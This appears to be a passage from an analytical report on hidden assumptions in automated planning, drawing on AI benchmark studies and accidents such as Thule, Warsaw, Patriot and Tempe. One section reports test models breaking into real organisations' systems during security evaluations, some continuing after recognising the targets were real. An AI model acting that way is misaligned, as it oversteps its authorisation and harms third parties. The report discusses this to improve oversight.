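A model that listed only one correct assumption per task, and no incorrect ones, would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 180/676, or 0.27, giving an F1 of 0.42.

Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a combination of two did best, with a precision of 0.810, a recall of 0.823 and an F1 of 0.816. But this scoring counted a match whenever both lists had an assumption in the same category, such as error handling. When Wu also required the two descriptions to name the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66, which works out to about 450 of the 676 assumptions. The lower figure matters more for a preview, because an operator can't do much knowing only that the plan assumes something about searching. That figure is approximate, because the software that judged whether two descriptions matched agreed with human judgement on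 24 of 30 sample pairs.

These scores may understate what the best current models can do, since the open-weight models were small enough to run on one workstation's graphics card. GPT-4o did better, with 0.88 on the lenient score and 0.81 on the strict one, but it had also written the reference lists, which inflates its score. More seriously, if GPT-4o overlooked an assumption, the reference list lacks it, and no model could earn credit for finding it. Two developers reviewed the 111 entries for thirty of the tasks and kept 109, but they were judging whether each entry was valid, not looking for missing ones. The scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o's lists, and a perfect score would not show that a model had found every assumption.

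Some of the errors would be serious in a preview. In one case, the model reported that login tokens expired after an hour, though the code contained no expiry, and an operator might rely on a false statement like that. In another, the model missed that a program kept its users' details only in memory, because no name in the code suggested storage.

The wording and timing of the request for assumptions made a large difference. In a preliminary comparison on thirty tasks, Wu's prompt about the finished code scored 0.59, while asking for a list of assumptions scored 0.41 and asking the model what questions it would raise before coding scored 0.37. Preview software should probably ask for assumptions once a plan exists, when there are definite choices to examine. A model asked at that point doesn't need any insight into its own workings, because it can read the order and the plan side by side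 and write "flies each stretch once" whether or not it made the plan.

Editing the list can also introduce errors. When Wu's system rewrote only the code linked to a changed assumption, 83% of the revised programs still compiled, compared with all of them when a model reworked or rewrote the whole program. Most failures occurred because changing one decision broke the code for another. Changing "one pass" to "three" could similarly make the battery estimate wrong, so the software should recheck the entire plan after any edit.

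### Concepts a model has but doesn't apply

AssumptionMiner prompts a model to look for assumptions. An operator's order normally doesn't, so it matters how well models notice them when told only to carry out a job. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user asks the model to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two can share them for a podcast. The phone's sound balance is set far to the right, so whoever wears the left earbud would hear very little. The model can discover this by reading the audio settings, which the request doesn't mention.

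A model passed a scenario only if it met every requirement, stated or not. GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, though it met an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the pass rate doesn't show how often models go wrong on everyday requests.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met some requirements and missed others, concentrating on cases where the model could have found the missing information. In one common pattern, the model acted on what it saw first and never checked for calendar conflicts or looked at the existing accessibility settings. Drone software could likewise have access to a list of local events and never open it. Extended reasoning helped little, raising scores by about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude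 Opus 4.5 and leaving the other models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. Requiring the software to open the list before planning seems more worthwhile than extending its reasoning.

The test didn't allow questions to the user, so it was harder than a plan preview would be. But it is fairly close to the situation after departure, when the radio link may be down.

In *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on simulated devices in a home, a car and a phone. Across 2,560 tasks in ordinary conversational wording, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 88.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 82.0%. The team also worded each of 314 separate tasks in eight ways. In the implicit wording, for example, a request to set a bedroom lamp to 20% brightness became "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer." Astra's success rate fell from about 81%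 with the most rigid wording to about 45% with the implicit wording, a drop of 36.3 points.

Astra's drop in accuracy is partly due to the scoring, which still used the original target even though nobody could work out 20% from "a little dimmer". Its accuracy on individual device settings fell less, by 22.8 points, so it often got part of the request right. The result is better evidence about vague orders than about the model's common sense. When an order leaves out a value, the model has to choose one, and its choice often differs from what the person had in mind.

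A preview can handle this sort of gap quite well. The software could mark every value the order didn't supply, for instance "passes over each stretch: 1 (not specified in the order)". For any value set in the plan, a program could do this without a language model by comparing the plan's settings with those the operator gave.

Astra did much better with impossible requests, such as those for a device the home didn't have, and handled 89% of them correctly. The benchmark gave it a function for reporting that a request couldn't be carried out and why. Astra could also check each request against an inventory of devices, but there is no such inventory for things like tents beside a road.

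### Flaws that appear in the reasoning and not in the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether a problem came up in that reasoning. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave six models about 650 images, each with an instruction that had a hidden flaw. Some instructions referred to something that wasn't in the picture, or to "the computer" on a desk with several. Others relied on contradictory information or asked for something impossible. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 dealt correctly with the flaw in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 35%.

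When the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about the flaw, such as whether the object was there, o3 was right 83% of the time and GPT-4o 65%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so GPT-4o did only somewhat better than chance, but o3 could evidently detect many flaws that it hadn't raised. The questions were generic, one for each of the four kinds of flaw, so asking them didn't require knowing what was wrong with a particular picture. Drone software could ask a model a similar fixed set of questions about every plan, including whether any word in the order could refer to more than one thing on the ground.

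The team then had the models write their reasoning and their answer separately. GPT-4o identified the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning texts but only 17.7% of its answers. For o3 the gap was 14.5 points, and nearly all of it came from the images with contradictory information. Yan and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions discourages them from objecting. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it. An operator who saw only the final plan would miss warnings that the software had written in its reasoning. Copying those warnings into the preview would help, but most flaws would still go unreported, because GPT-4o's reasoning left out 59% of them.

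Requiring a question worked much better. When o3 could either ask a clarifying question or answer, it asked in only 14% of cases and its overall score barely changed. When the prompt required a question first, 95% of o3's questions and 96% of GPT-4o's concerned the hidden flaw. Two sentences of instruction produced this large gain, but every item in the test had a flaw to ask about. An order with nothing wrong would also produce a question, and the test doesn't show whether an operator could tell the important questions from the routine ones. Both models are also well behind current ones. Even so, answering one compulsory question before a flight takes the operator very little time.

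Newer models show a similar gap between what they report and what they do. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, had three models build structures from coloured blocks on the instructions of two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. The missing detail always matched the structure just built when Pia was speaking, but didn't in 8 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. The models saw the correct structure after each round, so they could learn whom to trust.

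In the first experiment the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On the incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.28 lower. Claude Opus 4.5's differed by only 0.1. In the second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and the model could ask one question per round for 5 points. Copying the previous structure whenever Lisa left something out would earn on average

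(4 × 10 − 8 × 10) / 12 ≈ −3.3 points

whereas asking and then building correctly would earn 10 − 5 = 5. Yet GPT-5.1, whose confidence had fallen the most, asked Lisa no questions at all. Gemini asked each speaker about twelve, so it wasted points on Pia, whose missing details it could have inferred.

A designer therefore can't rely on a model to stop and ask when it reports low confidence. The designer could add a rule outside the model that holds the plan for the operator whenever the stated confidence falls below a threshold. This would have helped GPT-5.1 with Lisa, but it would have helped Claude much less because Claude's ratings hardly changed.

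The models' explanations were less reliable than GPT-5.1's ratings. When asked afterwards to compare the speakers, all three models noted that Pia was easier to follow, but they claimed that Lisa had left out information more often. Both speakers had left it out equally often, but they differed in whether the context supplied it. The models were describing two speakers, not their own processing, so this is only indirect evidence about self-report. It shows that a model can respond to a real difference and then explain it wrongly.

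The same thing could happen in a preview that gives reasons. An operator can check the line "one pass over each stretch" against the routes on the map. If the preview adds "because the order suggested a quick look", the operator has nothing to check that reason against. Wu's format also requires a reason for every assumption, but Wu leaves open why a model makes one assumption rather than another, and expects that answering this will require tools that examine the inside of the model. Until such tools are dependable, a preview's description of the plan deserves more trust than the reasons it gives.

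### Asking the same model many times

Software can also look for unstated assumptions without asking a model to report them. It asks the model for several solutions to the same task, runs them on the same inputs and compares the results. If the results differ, the request probably has more than one reading, and the software can ask the user which one is right. For example, if seven of ten drone plans made one pass over the road and three made several, the comparison would reveal the single-pass default even if no one had suspected it.

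Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested how far this works with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, usually taking ten programs per task. Vague requests did produce more disagreement on average, but on many tasks all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong. Depending on the model, this happened on 10% to 16% of the tasks in MBPP, a collection of beginners' Python exercises, and on 18% to 32% of those in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. One MBPP exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes text with numbers. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's author wanted the largest whole number.

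The researchers also tested versions of the exercises with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. With these, identical wrong answers appeared on 23% to 55% of the MBPP tasks. The changes made almost no difference to the rate on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that many of the shared errors there came from hard problems rather than misread requests. MBPP is therefore the better guide to what might happen with an operator's order.

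More samples reduce the problem, and the arithmetic is the same as for a run of exercises without a surprise. If ε is the chance of a different reading in each independent sample, and δ is the chance of never seeing one, the number of samples needed, rounded up, is

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

With ε and δ both at 0.05, log 0.05 / log 0.95 is 58.4, so *k* is 59. Fifty-nine identical samples show with 95% confidence that the model gives a different reading less than 5% of the time. Ten identical samples lower that limit only to about 26%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300.

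The formula depends only on how the model habitually reads the instruction, so it can't show whether that reading is right. If a model always takes "village" to mean a cluster of mapped buildings, it will draw the same boundary 59 times, or 5,900, even if the operator meant something else.

Agreement also depends on the inputs used for the comparison, because two programs count as the same if they give the same results on the inputs tried. For example, two drone plans that would treat a camp differently look identical in a simulator without camps. When Richter and Papadakis replaced each benchmark's own tests with inputs written by a language model, Claude's rate of identical wrong answers rose slightly on most of the vague benchmarks, but fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

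The researchers also simulated a conversation in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed, and another language model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of correct solutions rose from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the programs agreed on a wrong answer from the start, so GPT-4.1-mini asked no questions and gave the user a wrong solution.

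The questions covered only the differences between the programs. If a set of drone plans differed in altitude but all treated the village the same way, the software would ask only about altitude. After answering, the operator might think that somebody had checked the rest of the order too. Differences between samples are worth showing in a preview, but a line saying that all the samples agreed could do more harm than good.

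### Using a second model as reviewer

A model from another developer may miss different assumptions from the first. Wu's results give this some support. Nearly half the assumptions that Alibaba's Qwen model missed were about a program's inputs, while DeepSeek's misses were most often about error handling. Qwen's recall was 0.753 and DeepSeek's was 0.732, and combining their lists raised recall to 0.823.

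If the two had missed assumptions independently, both would have missed 0.247 × 0.268, or about 6.6% of them. The combined list missed 17.7%. As with Knight and Leveson's student programs, a second version helped, but less than independence would predict. The comparison is rough because the method for combining the lists dropped low-confidence entries, possibly including some correct ones. The comparison also uses the lenient scoring by category.

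A second copy of the same model is likely to be a weaker reviewer. In Richter and Papadakis's study, separate requests to one model produced identical wrong programs, and an eleventh request, this time for a reviewer's opinion, could easily start from the same misreading. GPT-4o's lists matched its own references more closely than any other model's lists did, though some of that may reflect greater skill.

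Before relying on this kind of review, a programme would need to know how often the two models make the same mistake, which their separate error rates don't show. It could measure this by giving both models a set of orders with known gaps. Suppose the first model misses 30 gaps out of 100 and the second, the reviewer, misses 25. If 20 of those are the same gaps, the reviewer catches only a third of the gaps the first model missed, although it finds three-quarters of all 100.

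Both models would also usually work from the same material. If the camp went up last week, it won't be on the map or in any training text, so models from two different companies will both treat the field as empty. Giving the reviewer this morning's pictures or the liaison officer's latest report might help more than choosing one from a different developer.

### From code and household devices to vehicles

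The results from code should carry over best to implicit defaults. A model that can identify that a program stops at the first matching pair could probably identify that a search routine stops after one pass, if it has the routine's code. AssumptionMiner supplies the whole program. When the language model only translates speech into instructions, it receives the order and the name "search", but not the vendor's code behind that name. It could prompt the operator for the number of passes, but it couldn't report that the routine makes one unless the vendor supplied it with a description of the defaults.

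Language models also look promising for identifying ontology mismatches, for the same reason. A model given the planner's definition of a village as a cluster of buildings might well state that people also live in tents. AssumptionMiner wouldn't prompt for this, because its six categories cover inputs, data formats, errors, storage, performance and security. It would need categories for people, places and times.

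The lists could also become very long. If eleven lines of code contain about four assumptions, a plan for six vehicles could easily contain dozens. An operator with only a few minutes needs to see the three or four that matter. AssumptionMiner's severity ratings are meant to help pick those out, but the F1 scores don't measure how good the ratings are.

The household and phone tests are easier for the models than a road search would be. Their designers made sure that the model could find each hidden fact somewhere, in a setting or a list of devices, whereas the market may not be in anything the software can read. Mistakes also matter less in these tests, since a lamp at the wrong brightness does no lasting harm. Zhu and colleagues state that their results don't establish readiness for controlling real devices, and they name vehicles among the systems where direct transfer could be dangerous.

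A direct test for vehicles would not be hard to set up. Researchers could write some orders with planted gaps and others with none, then have a model list its assumptions after completing each plan. They would count the gaps it named and the false or useless lines it added, and separately score the gaps it had enough information to find. Based on the evidence from code and devices, a model that could read the planner's routines would probably name the single pass fairly often. It would have a reasonable chance of naming the tents if it also had the planner's definition of a village. It would be much less likely to name the market unless a rule made it check a calendar or ask a local resident.

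## What accidents show about assumptions nobody had listed

Investigators' reports can show, at least for particular cases, that unlisted assumptions cause real accidents. The tent and market examples can't, because they are invented. Each case below raises four questions: what the system relied on, whether anything inside the system represented it, whether an outside reviewer found it or could have, and whether a check on results would have caught the trouble in time.

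### A moonrise reported as an attack

Smith used the false missile warning at Thule in 1960 to argue about proofs of correctness. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS* (Ballistic Missile Early Warning System) describes the same event from the viewpoint of the people running the radars. Thule began operating on 1 October. Four days later, the rising Moon set off alarm level five, the highest at the time, at the air defence headquarters in Colorado. The radars swept the sky with two fans of pulses, one above the other, and the Moon entered the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one.

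The system treated anything that crossed its radar fans as a possible missile. Its computer apparently had no way to recognise the Moon, since the engineers fixed the problem by keeping the Moon's echoes from reaching it. An outside reviewer could have found this gap. US Army engineers had bounced radar signals off the Moon in 1946, and a reviewer who knew of that work might have asked what a much larger radar would pick up at moonrise.

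The staff did catch the error by checking the system's results. In a real attack, the system would have gone on to predict where the missiles would land. No predictions appeared, so the staff treated the alarm as false. Smith's version gives other reasons for doubt, including Khrushchev's presence in New York, and both accounts could be true. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, adds that the warning came with a certainty of 99.9%, whereas the official history mentions only the alarm level. If the figure is right, it was calculated using a model that didn't account for the Moon.

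Maintenance test equipment and vehicles driving near the antennas later produced false signals too, which staff could discount because they appeared in only one fan. Satellites and their fragments then caused false alarms by crossing both fans, at Thule and at a second site in Alaska, until engineers installed another modification in July 1961. Each remedy dealt with one source of false signals, so excluding the Moon did nothing about satellites, even though they had been in orbit since 1957.

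### Nine seconds on a wet runway

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions under which the aircraft's software would let the pilots use two of their three means of slowing down. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers turn engine thrust forwards. Write C for a main landing gear leg compressed by a load of at least 6,300 kg, W for its wheel speed in knots, and L and R for left and right:

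- Spoilers: (C_L and C_R) or (W_L > 72 and W_R > 72)
- Reversers: C_L and C_R

Earlier pilots had reported sudden wind changes near the runway, so the crew came in about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start, but the left leg didn't compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Water on the runway may also have kept the wheels from spinning up. The spoilers would have pressed the left wheels down earlier, but the software was designed to keep them retracted until that leg compressed.

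The delay probably mattered a great deal. The Main Commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway, which puts its stopping distance from full touchdown at about 1,585 metres. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and the aircraft was moving at 170 knots over the ground when the right wheels touched, compared with 154 knots nine seconds later. Braking from the first contact would therefore have taken roughly

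1,585 × (170 / 154)² ≈ 1,930 metres

with 2,030 metres available. This is a rough figure, because it assumes that the aircraft could have slowed equally well from the start.

The software represented the loads and wheel speeds precisely, but it had no category for an aircraft that a pilot would consider on the runway but that did not meet the software's conditions. This is an ontology mismatch like the one over "village", except that here the manual described the software's category, so an outside reviewer could have asked whether every real landing would satisfy it. After the accident, Ladkin rewrote the manual's description of the brakes in a formal notation in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, and reported that this helped to identify ambiguities and gaps.

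The pilot noticed within moments that the brakes weren't working and asked his colleague for help. The crew had no way to override the conditions, so they could act on the problem only by taking off again, which the Main Commission judged still feasible. The Commission recommended studying an emergency override. An override would have its own risk, since the conditions keep reversers and spoilers from deploying by mistake in the air.

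The report attributes the accident mainly to the crew's decisions rather than the software, above all the decision to land with a tailwind that their instruments showed was well over the 10-knot limit. It lists the aircraft's design and an incomplete manual as further influences.

### Two friendly aircraft and the Patriot

Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify and engage targets largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The two failures had different causes.

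The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the classification rules were very broad because they covered many kinds of missile from around the world. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The rules also treated failure to reply to an electronic identification signal as evidence that an object was hostile.

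The Tornado's transponder, which should have replied to the Patriot battery's identification signal, had a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode. Treating silence as evidence of an enemy resembles the closed-world assumption, which takes anything missing from the records to be false. The software contained the rule about silence, but apparently nothing in it allowed for a friendly aircraft that couldn't reply.

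The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have prevented the shot. But the crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to engage early and trust the system. They also had little information about what else was in the air, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

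The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. By then, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was fired, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile where the interceptor was heading, but its seeker found the F/A-18.

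Of these cases, this one most resembles a misleading plan preview, because the system acted on a different sense of a word than the operator intended. However, the automatic mode was a software setting, so a display could have shown "returning to ready will fire at the current track". The problem with the order was therefore one of display or training. The standby rule was also meant to be an independent safeguard, yet it depended on the officer remembering which mode the batteries were in.

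Outside review had found much of this in advance. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about reliance on the automatic mode, and he recalls a member of the Army's later investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the identification system's poor performance "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had already shown it. Better lists of assumptions would have added little here unless somebody acted on them.

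The Board also identified an assumption about the war as a whole. Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days it engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Its two mistaken engagements amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, a low rate, but they made up 18% of its 11 engagements. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. An operator looking at one track couldn't see these rates, and so wouldn't see that the assumption had failed.

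### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (about 115 metres) away. According to the crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels over 100 metres in that time. The software labelled her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path.

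Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' explanation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". So the sensors worked, but the design left out the possibility that someone might cross there on foot, which is a clear example of an unlisted assumption.

A reviewer could have found the unlisted assumption by visiting the road, which was part of an established test route. The wide median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, with signs telling people not to cross. At the investigators' request, the city counted pedestrians there for a day and recorded 66, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. A reviewer who checked only accident records would have missed the assumption, because the records showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there in ten years.

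Several safeguards that didn't depend on predicting jaywalkers were missing or switched off. Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system disabled both during tests. Uber's software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that it couldn't avoid a collision. It was designed not to brake hard just to lessen an impact, and relied instead on the driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, so a better model of pedestrians was only one possible remedy.

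Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune. That result is encouraging for jaywalkers, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle a kind of road user the designers haven't considered, because the engineers already knew what this test would contain.

### Security tests that reached real organisations

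Language models have the concepts that these older systems lacked, but things can still go wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. This is the company's own account rather than an official investigation, though Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

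The models' task in the exercises was to break into fictional targets. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment, and neither knew. The lack of internet access was therefore a listed assumption that nobody had checked. A second assumption, that anything the models could reach was part of the exercise, was unlisted, since the prompt included no limits on where they could look.

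The models did have signs that the targets were real, and their written reasoning mentioned them:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real. It carried on each time, and in two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its next step would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026, and never reconsidered.
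- An internal research model attacked a real system too, but stopped after working out that its target had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better but warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison. For plan previews, the Mythos 5 run is the most troubling. The model named the right doubt and then dismissed it, so a preview written afterward might have been clean. It would have been safer to show the operator every doubt the model had raised, including those it had settled.

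Testing the network connection beforehand could have exposed the false assumption. Watching the logs could have revealed the consequences within hours. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic found all three in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

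### The cases compared

| Case | What the system relied on | Represented inside it? | Outside review | Check on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Objects crossing the radar fans may be missiles | The Moon apparently wasn't | Could have found it | Caught it in time |
| Warsaw, 1993 | A landed aircraft meets the load or wheel-speed conditions | The conditions were; landings outside them weren't | Could have found it | Crew noticed, but couldn't override |
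| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | A silent object on this flight path is a missile | The rule was; a silent friend apparently wasn't | Exercises had shown the identification problem | A delay would probably have worked |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | The track is real, and "ready" permits firing | The automatic mode was | Had warned about the automatic mode | Investigators thought so; Hawley disagrees |
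| Tempe, 2018 | Pedestrians cross at crosswalks | No | A site visit could have found it | An attentive driver probably had time |
| AI tests, 2026 | There is no internet access | Yes, but nobody checked it | A connection test could have found it | One model stopped, but too late |

The disagreement over the F/A-18 is about the seconds after launch. An Army board decided that the officer had enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight, while Hawley considers that judgement hindsight.

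Hindsight also affects the column on outside review. After an accident, it is easy to find somebody who knew about Moon echoes or had watched people cross the road, but a reviewer beforehand would have had to pick that fact out of thousands of others. The Patriot cases are stronger evidence because the warnings came first. They also suggest that finding an assumption doesn't guarantee that an organisation will act on it.

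The cases also suggest that unrepresented assumptions are only part of the problem. Tempe and Thule are good examples of them, but in the other cases some of the relevant information was already in the software or the prompt, where a better display or a simple test could have used it.

### How often unlisted assumptions cause failures

These cases don't show how often accidents involve a failed assumption, because each was chosen for having one. It would be just as easy to collect accidents caused by worn bearings or ignored alarms.

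Even with a complete collection of accidents, somebody would still have to decide what caused each one. Under the definition by behaviour, a system that worked as designed and still did harm must have been acting on something false, so almost any such accident could count as a failed assumption. Investigators also emphasise different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry into the same shootdown found several other contributing factors, including the missile classification rules. A researcher might therefore file the accident under broken equipment or bad requirements, depending on which finding they used.

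Studies of whole sets of failures suggest that faulty requirements are common. Robyn Lutz's "Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems" (1993) examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came most often from differences between the written requirements and those the spacecraft actually needed, and from misunderstandings of how the software connected to the rest of the system. The first source is close to an unlisted assumption. However, errors that survive testing may differ from the ones found during it.

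"Out of Control", a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, traces 44% of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems mainly to inadequate specification, the largest category. That figure could overstate the role of unlisted assumptions, because a specification can be inadequate when somebody thought of a danger but described it badly. It could also understate their role, because the guide counts later changes to equipment separately, and such a change can break an assumption that nobody wrote down.

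Data on automated vehicles are more plentiful, but they classify failures by component, which doesn't show whether the designers had considered the situation. "Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?" (2018), by Subho Banerjee and colleagues, analysed reports that manufacturers filed in California, including more than 5,000 occasions when a test vehicle's software or driver ended automated driving. It attributed 64% of these to the machine-learning system that perceives the surroundings and decides what to do. That category would include both the Tempe crash and a crash in which the software simply misread a pedestrian on a crosswalk.

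Anthropic is unusual in reporting the total number of runs as well as the number of failures. Its July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access. The assumption could have been false more often than that, because an environment could have been open to the internet in many other runs without a model going anywhere it shouldn't. Those runs would count as successes, just as the six drones' flight would on any day without a market. A tester therefore can't use the low rate of harm to judge how far to trust the statement in the prompt.

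A drone programme could collect better evidence by saving every preview before departure. After each serious failure, two people who hadn't worked on the software could independently decide whether the cause was a listed assumption that broke, one that nobody checked, a warning somebody ignored, or something missing from the preview. They would need to agree on the rules beforehand, because two inquiries described the Tornado so differently.

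Even then, it would take a long time to reliably estimate the share of serious failures that come from assumptions missing from the preview. If 12 of the first 30 did, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A safe programme might not have 30 serious failures in a decade, so it would have to include near misses and failed exercises, which may have different causes.

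## How much trust a clean preview deserves and how much it gets

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of failures that come from assumptions missing from the preview, so nobody can say exactly how much a clean preview should reassure an operator. Hypothetical figures can still show what the answer depends on and provide a standard to compare with how people behave in experiments.

### What a clean preview deserves

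Suppose a drone unit draws up 1,000 plans, and the software misreads the order in 100 of them. Sixty of those misreadings depend on something the software represents, such as the age of the map, and its checkers flag 54 of these (90%). They can't flag the other 40 misreadings, because the software has no data on what went wrong. The checkers also wrongly flag 45 of the 900 sound plans (5%).

That leaves 901 clean previews, of which 855 are sound plans and 46 are misreadings. A clean preview therefore roughly halves the chance that the plan is a misreading of the order, from 10% to 5.1% (46/901). That reduction is useful, but about one clean plan in twenty is still wrong. A warning is much more informative, because 54 of the 99 previews with warnings are misreadings, which raises the chance from 10% to about 55%.

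Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the general formula. Let *m* be the chance of a misreading, *r* the share of misreadings that depend on something represented, *d* the share of those that raise a warning, and *f* the rate of false warnings on sound plans:

P(misreading | clean) = *m*(1 − *rd*) / [*m*(1 − *rd*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)]

The product *rd* is the share of all misreadings that raise a warning. Better checkers increase *d*, but *d* can't go above 1, so *rd* can't go above *r*. Even with perfect warnings on everything the software represents, those 40 misreadings would still produce clean previews, and the chance would fall only from 5.1% to 4.5%. The engineers would gain more by leaving the checkers as they are and extending what the software represents to cover half of those 40, which would raise *r* to 0.8 and lower the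 chance to 3.2%.

If only 20% of misreadings depend on something the system represents, a clean preview lowers the chance of a misreading from 10% to 8.8%, so it justifies little extra trust. Perfect checkers would lower the chance to 8.6%.

### Why the represented share is hard to know

So the answer depends heavily on *r*, the hardest of the four numbers to measure. A represented assumption often triggers a warning in the log when it fails, but when an unrepresented one fails, the log looks normal, and the unit finds out only if somebody compares what the drones brought back with what the operator wanted.

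Suppose the unit's debriefs uncover all 60 misreadings of the first kind but only half of the other 40. The unit would put *r* at 60/80, or 75%, instead of 60%. It would also count only 26 of the 46 misreadings among its 901 clean previews and conclude that the risk was 2.9%. Estimates of unseen surprises from exercise records have the same weakness, since they start from the surprises that somebody noticed.

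The represented share probably also falls when the drones go somewhere new. Engineers tend to add a category after something has gone wrong, so the software's categories come to fit the places where the drones have already flown. Suppose that in an unfamiliar district the software misreads 20% of orders, and only 20% of those misreadings depend on anything it represents. With the same checkers, a plan with a clean preview then has a 17.7% chance of being wrong.

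The operator could not tell this from the screen. Warnings would appear on 7.6% of plans, compared with 9.9% in the first example, so the operator would see slightly fewer warnings in the place where the software was wrong twice as often. This is an argument from how people build software, not a measurement. An unfamiliar place might also set off more false warnings, which would at least put the operator on guard. But the possibility is worrying because the operator knows least about a new district and most needs the preview there.

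### Experiments with recommendations that were sometimes wrong

Much of the evidence on how operators respond comes from experiments that use the three-level transparency model to vary how much a display shows. In one experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display level in each. In three missions per block, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

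Bhaskara's 2017 review for Australia's defence science agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reports that when the display gave the agent's reasons, participants accepted 87% of the right recommendations and rejected 67% of the wrong ones. Those rates were 11 and 12 percentage points higher than with the plan alone. When the display also showed what the agent was unsure of, in lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", the rates rose to 89% and 81%. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no extra workload.

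The uncertainty lines led participants to turn down more of the wrong plans but no more of the right ones, so the lines did more than make people generally suspicious.

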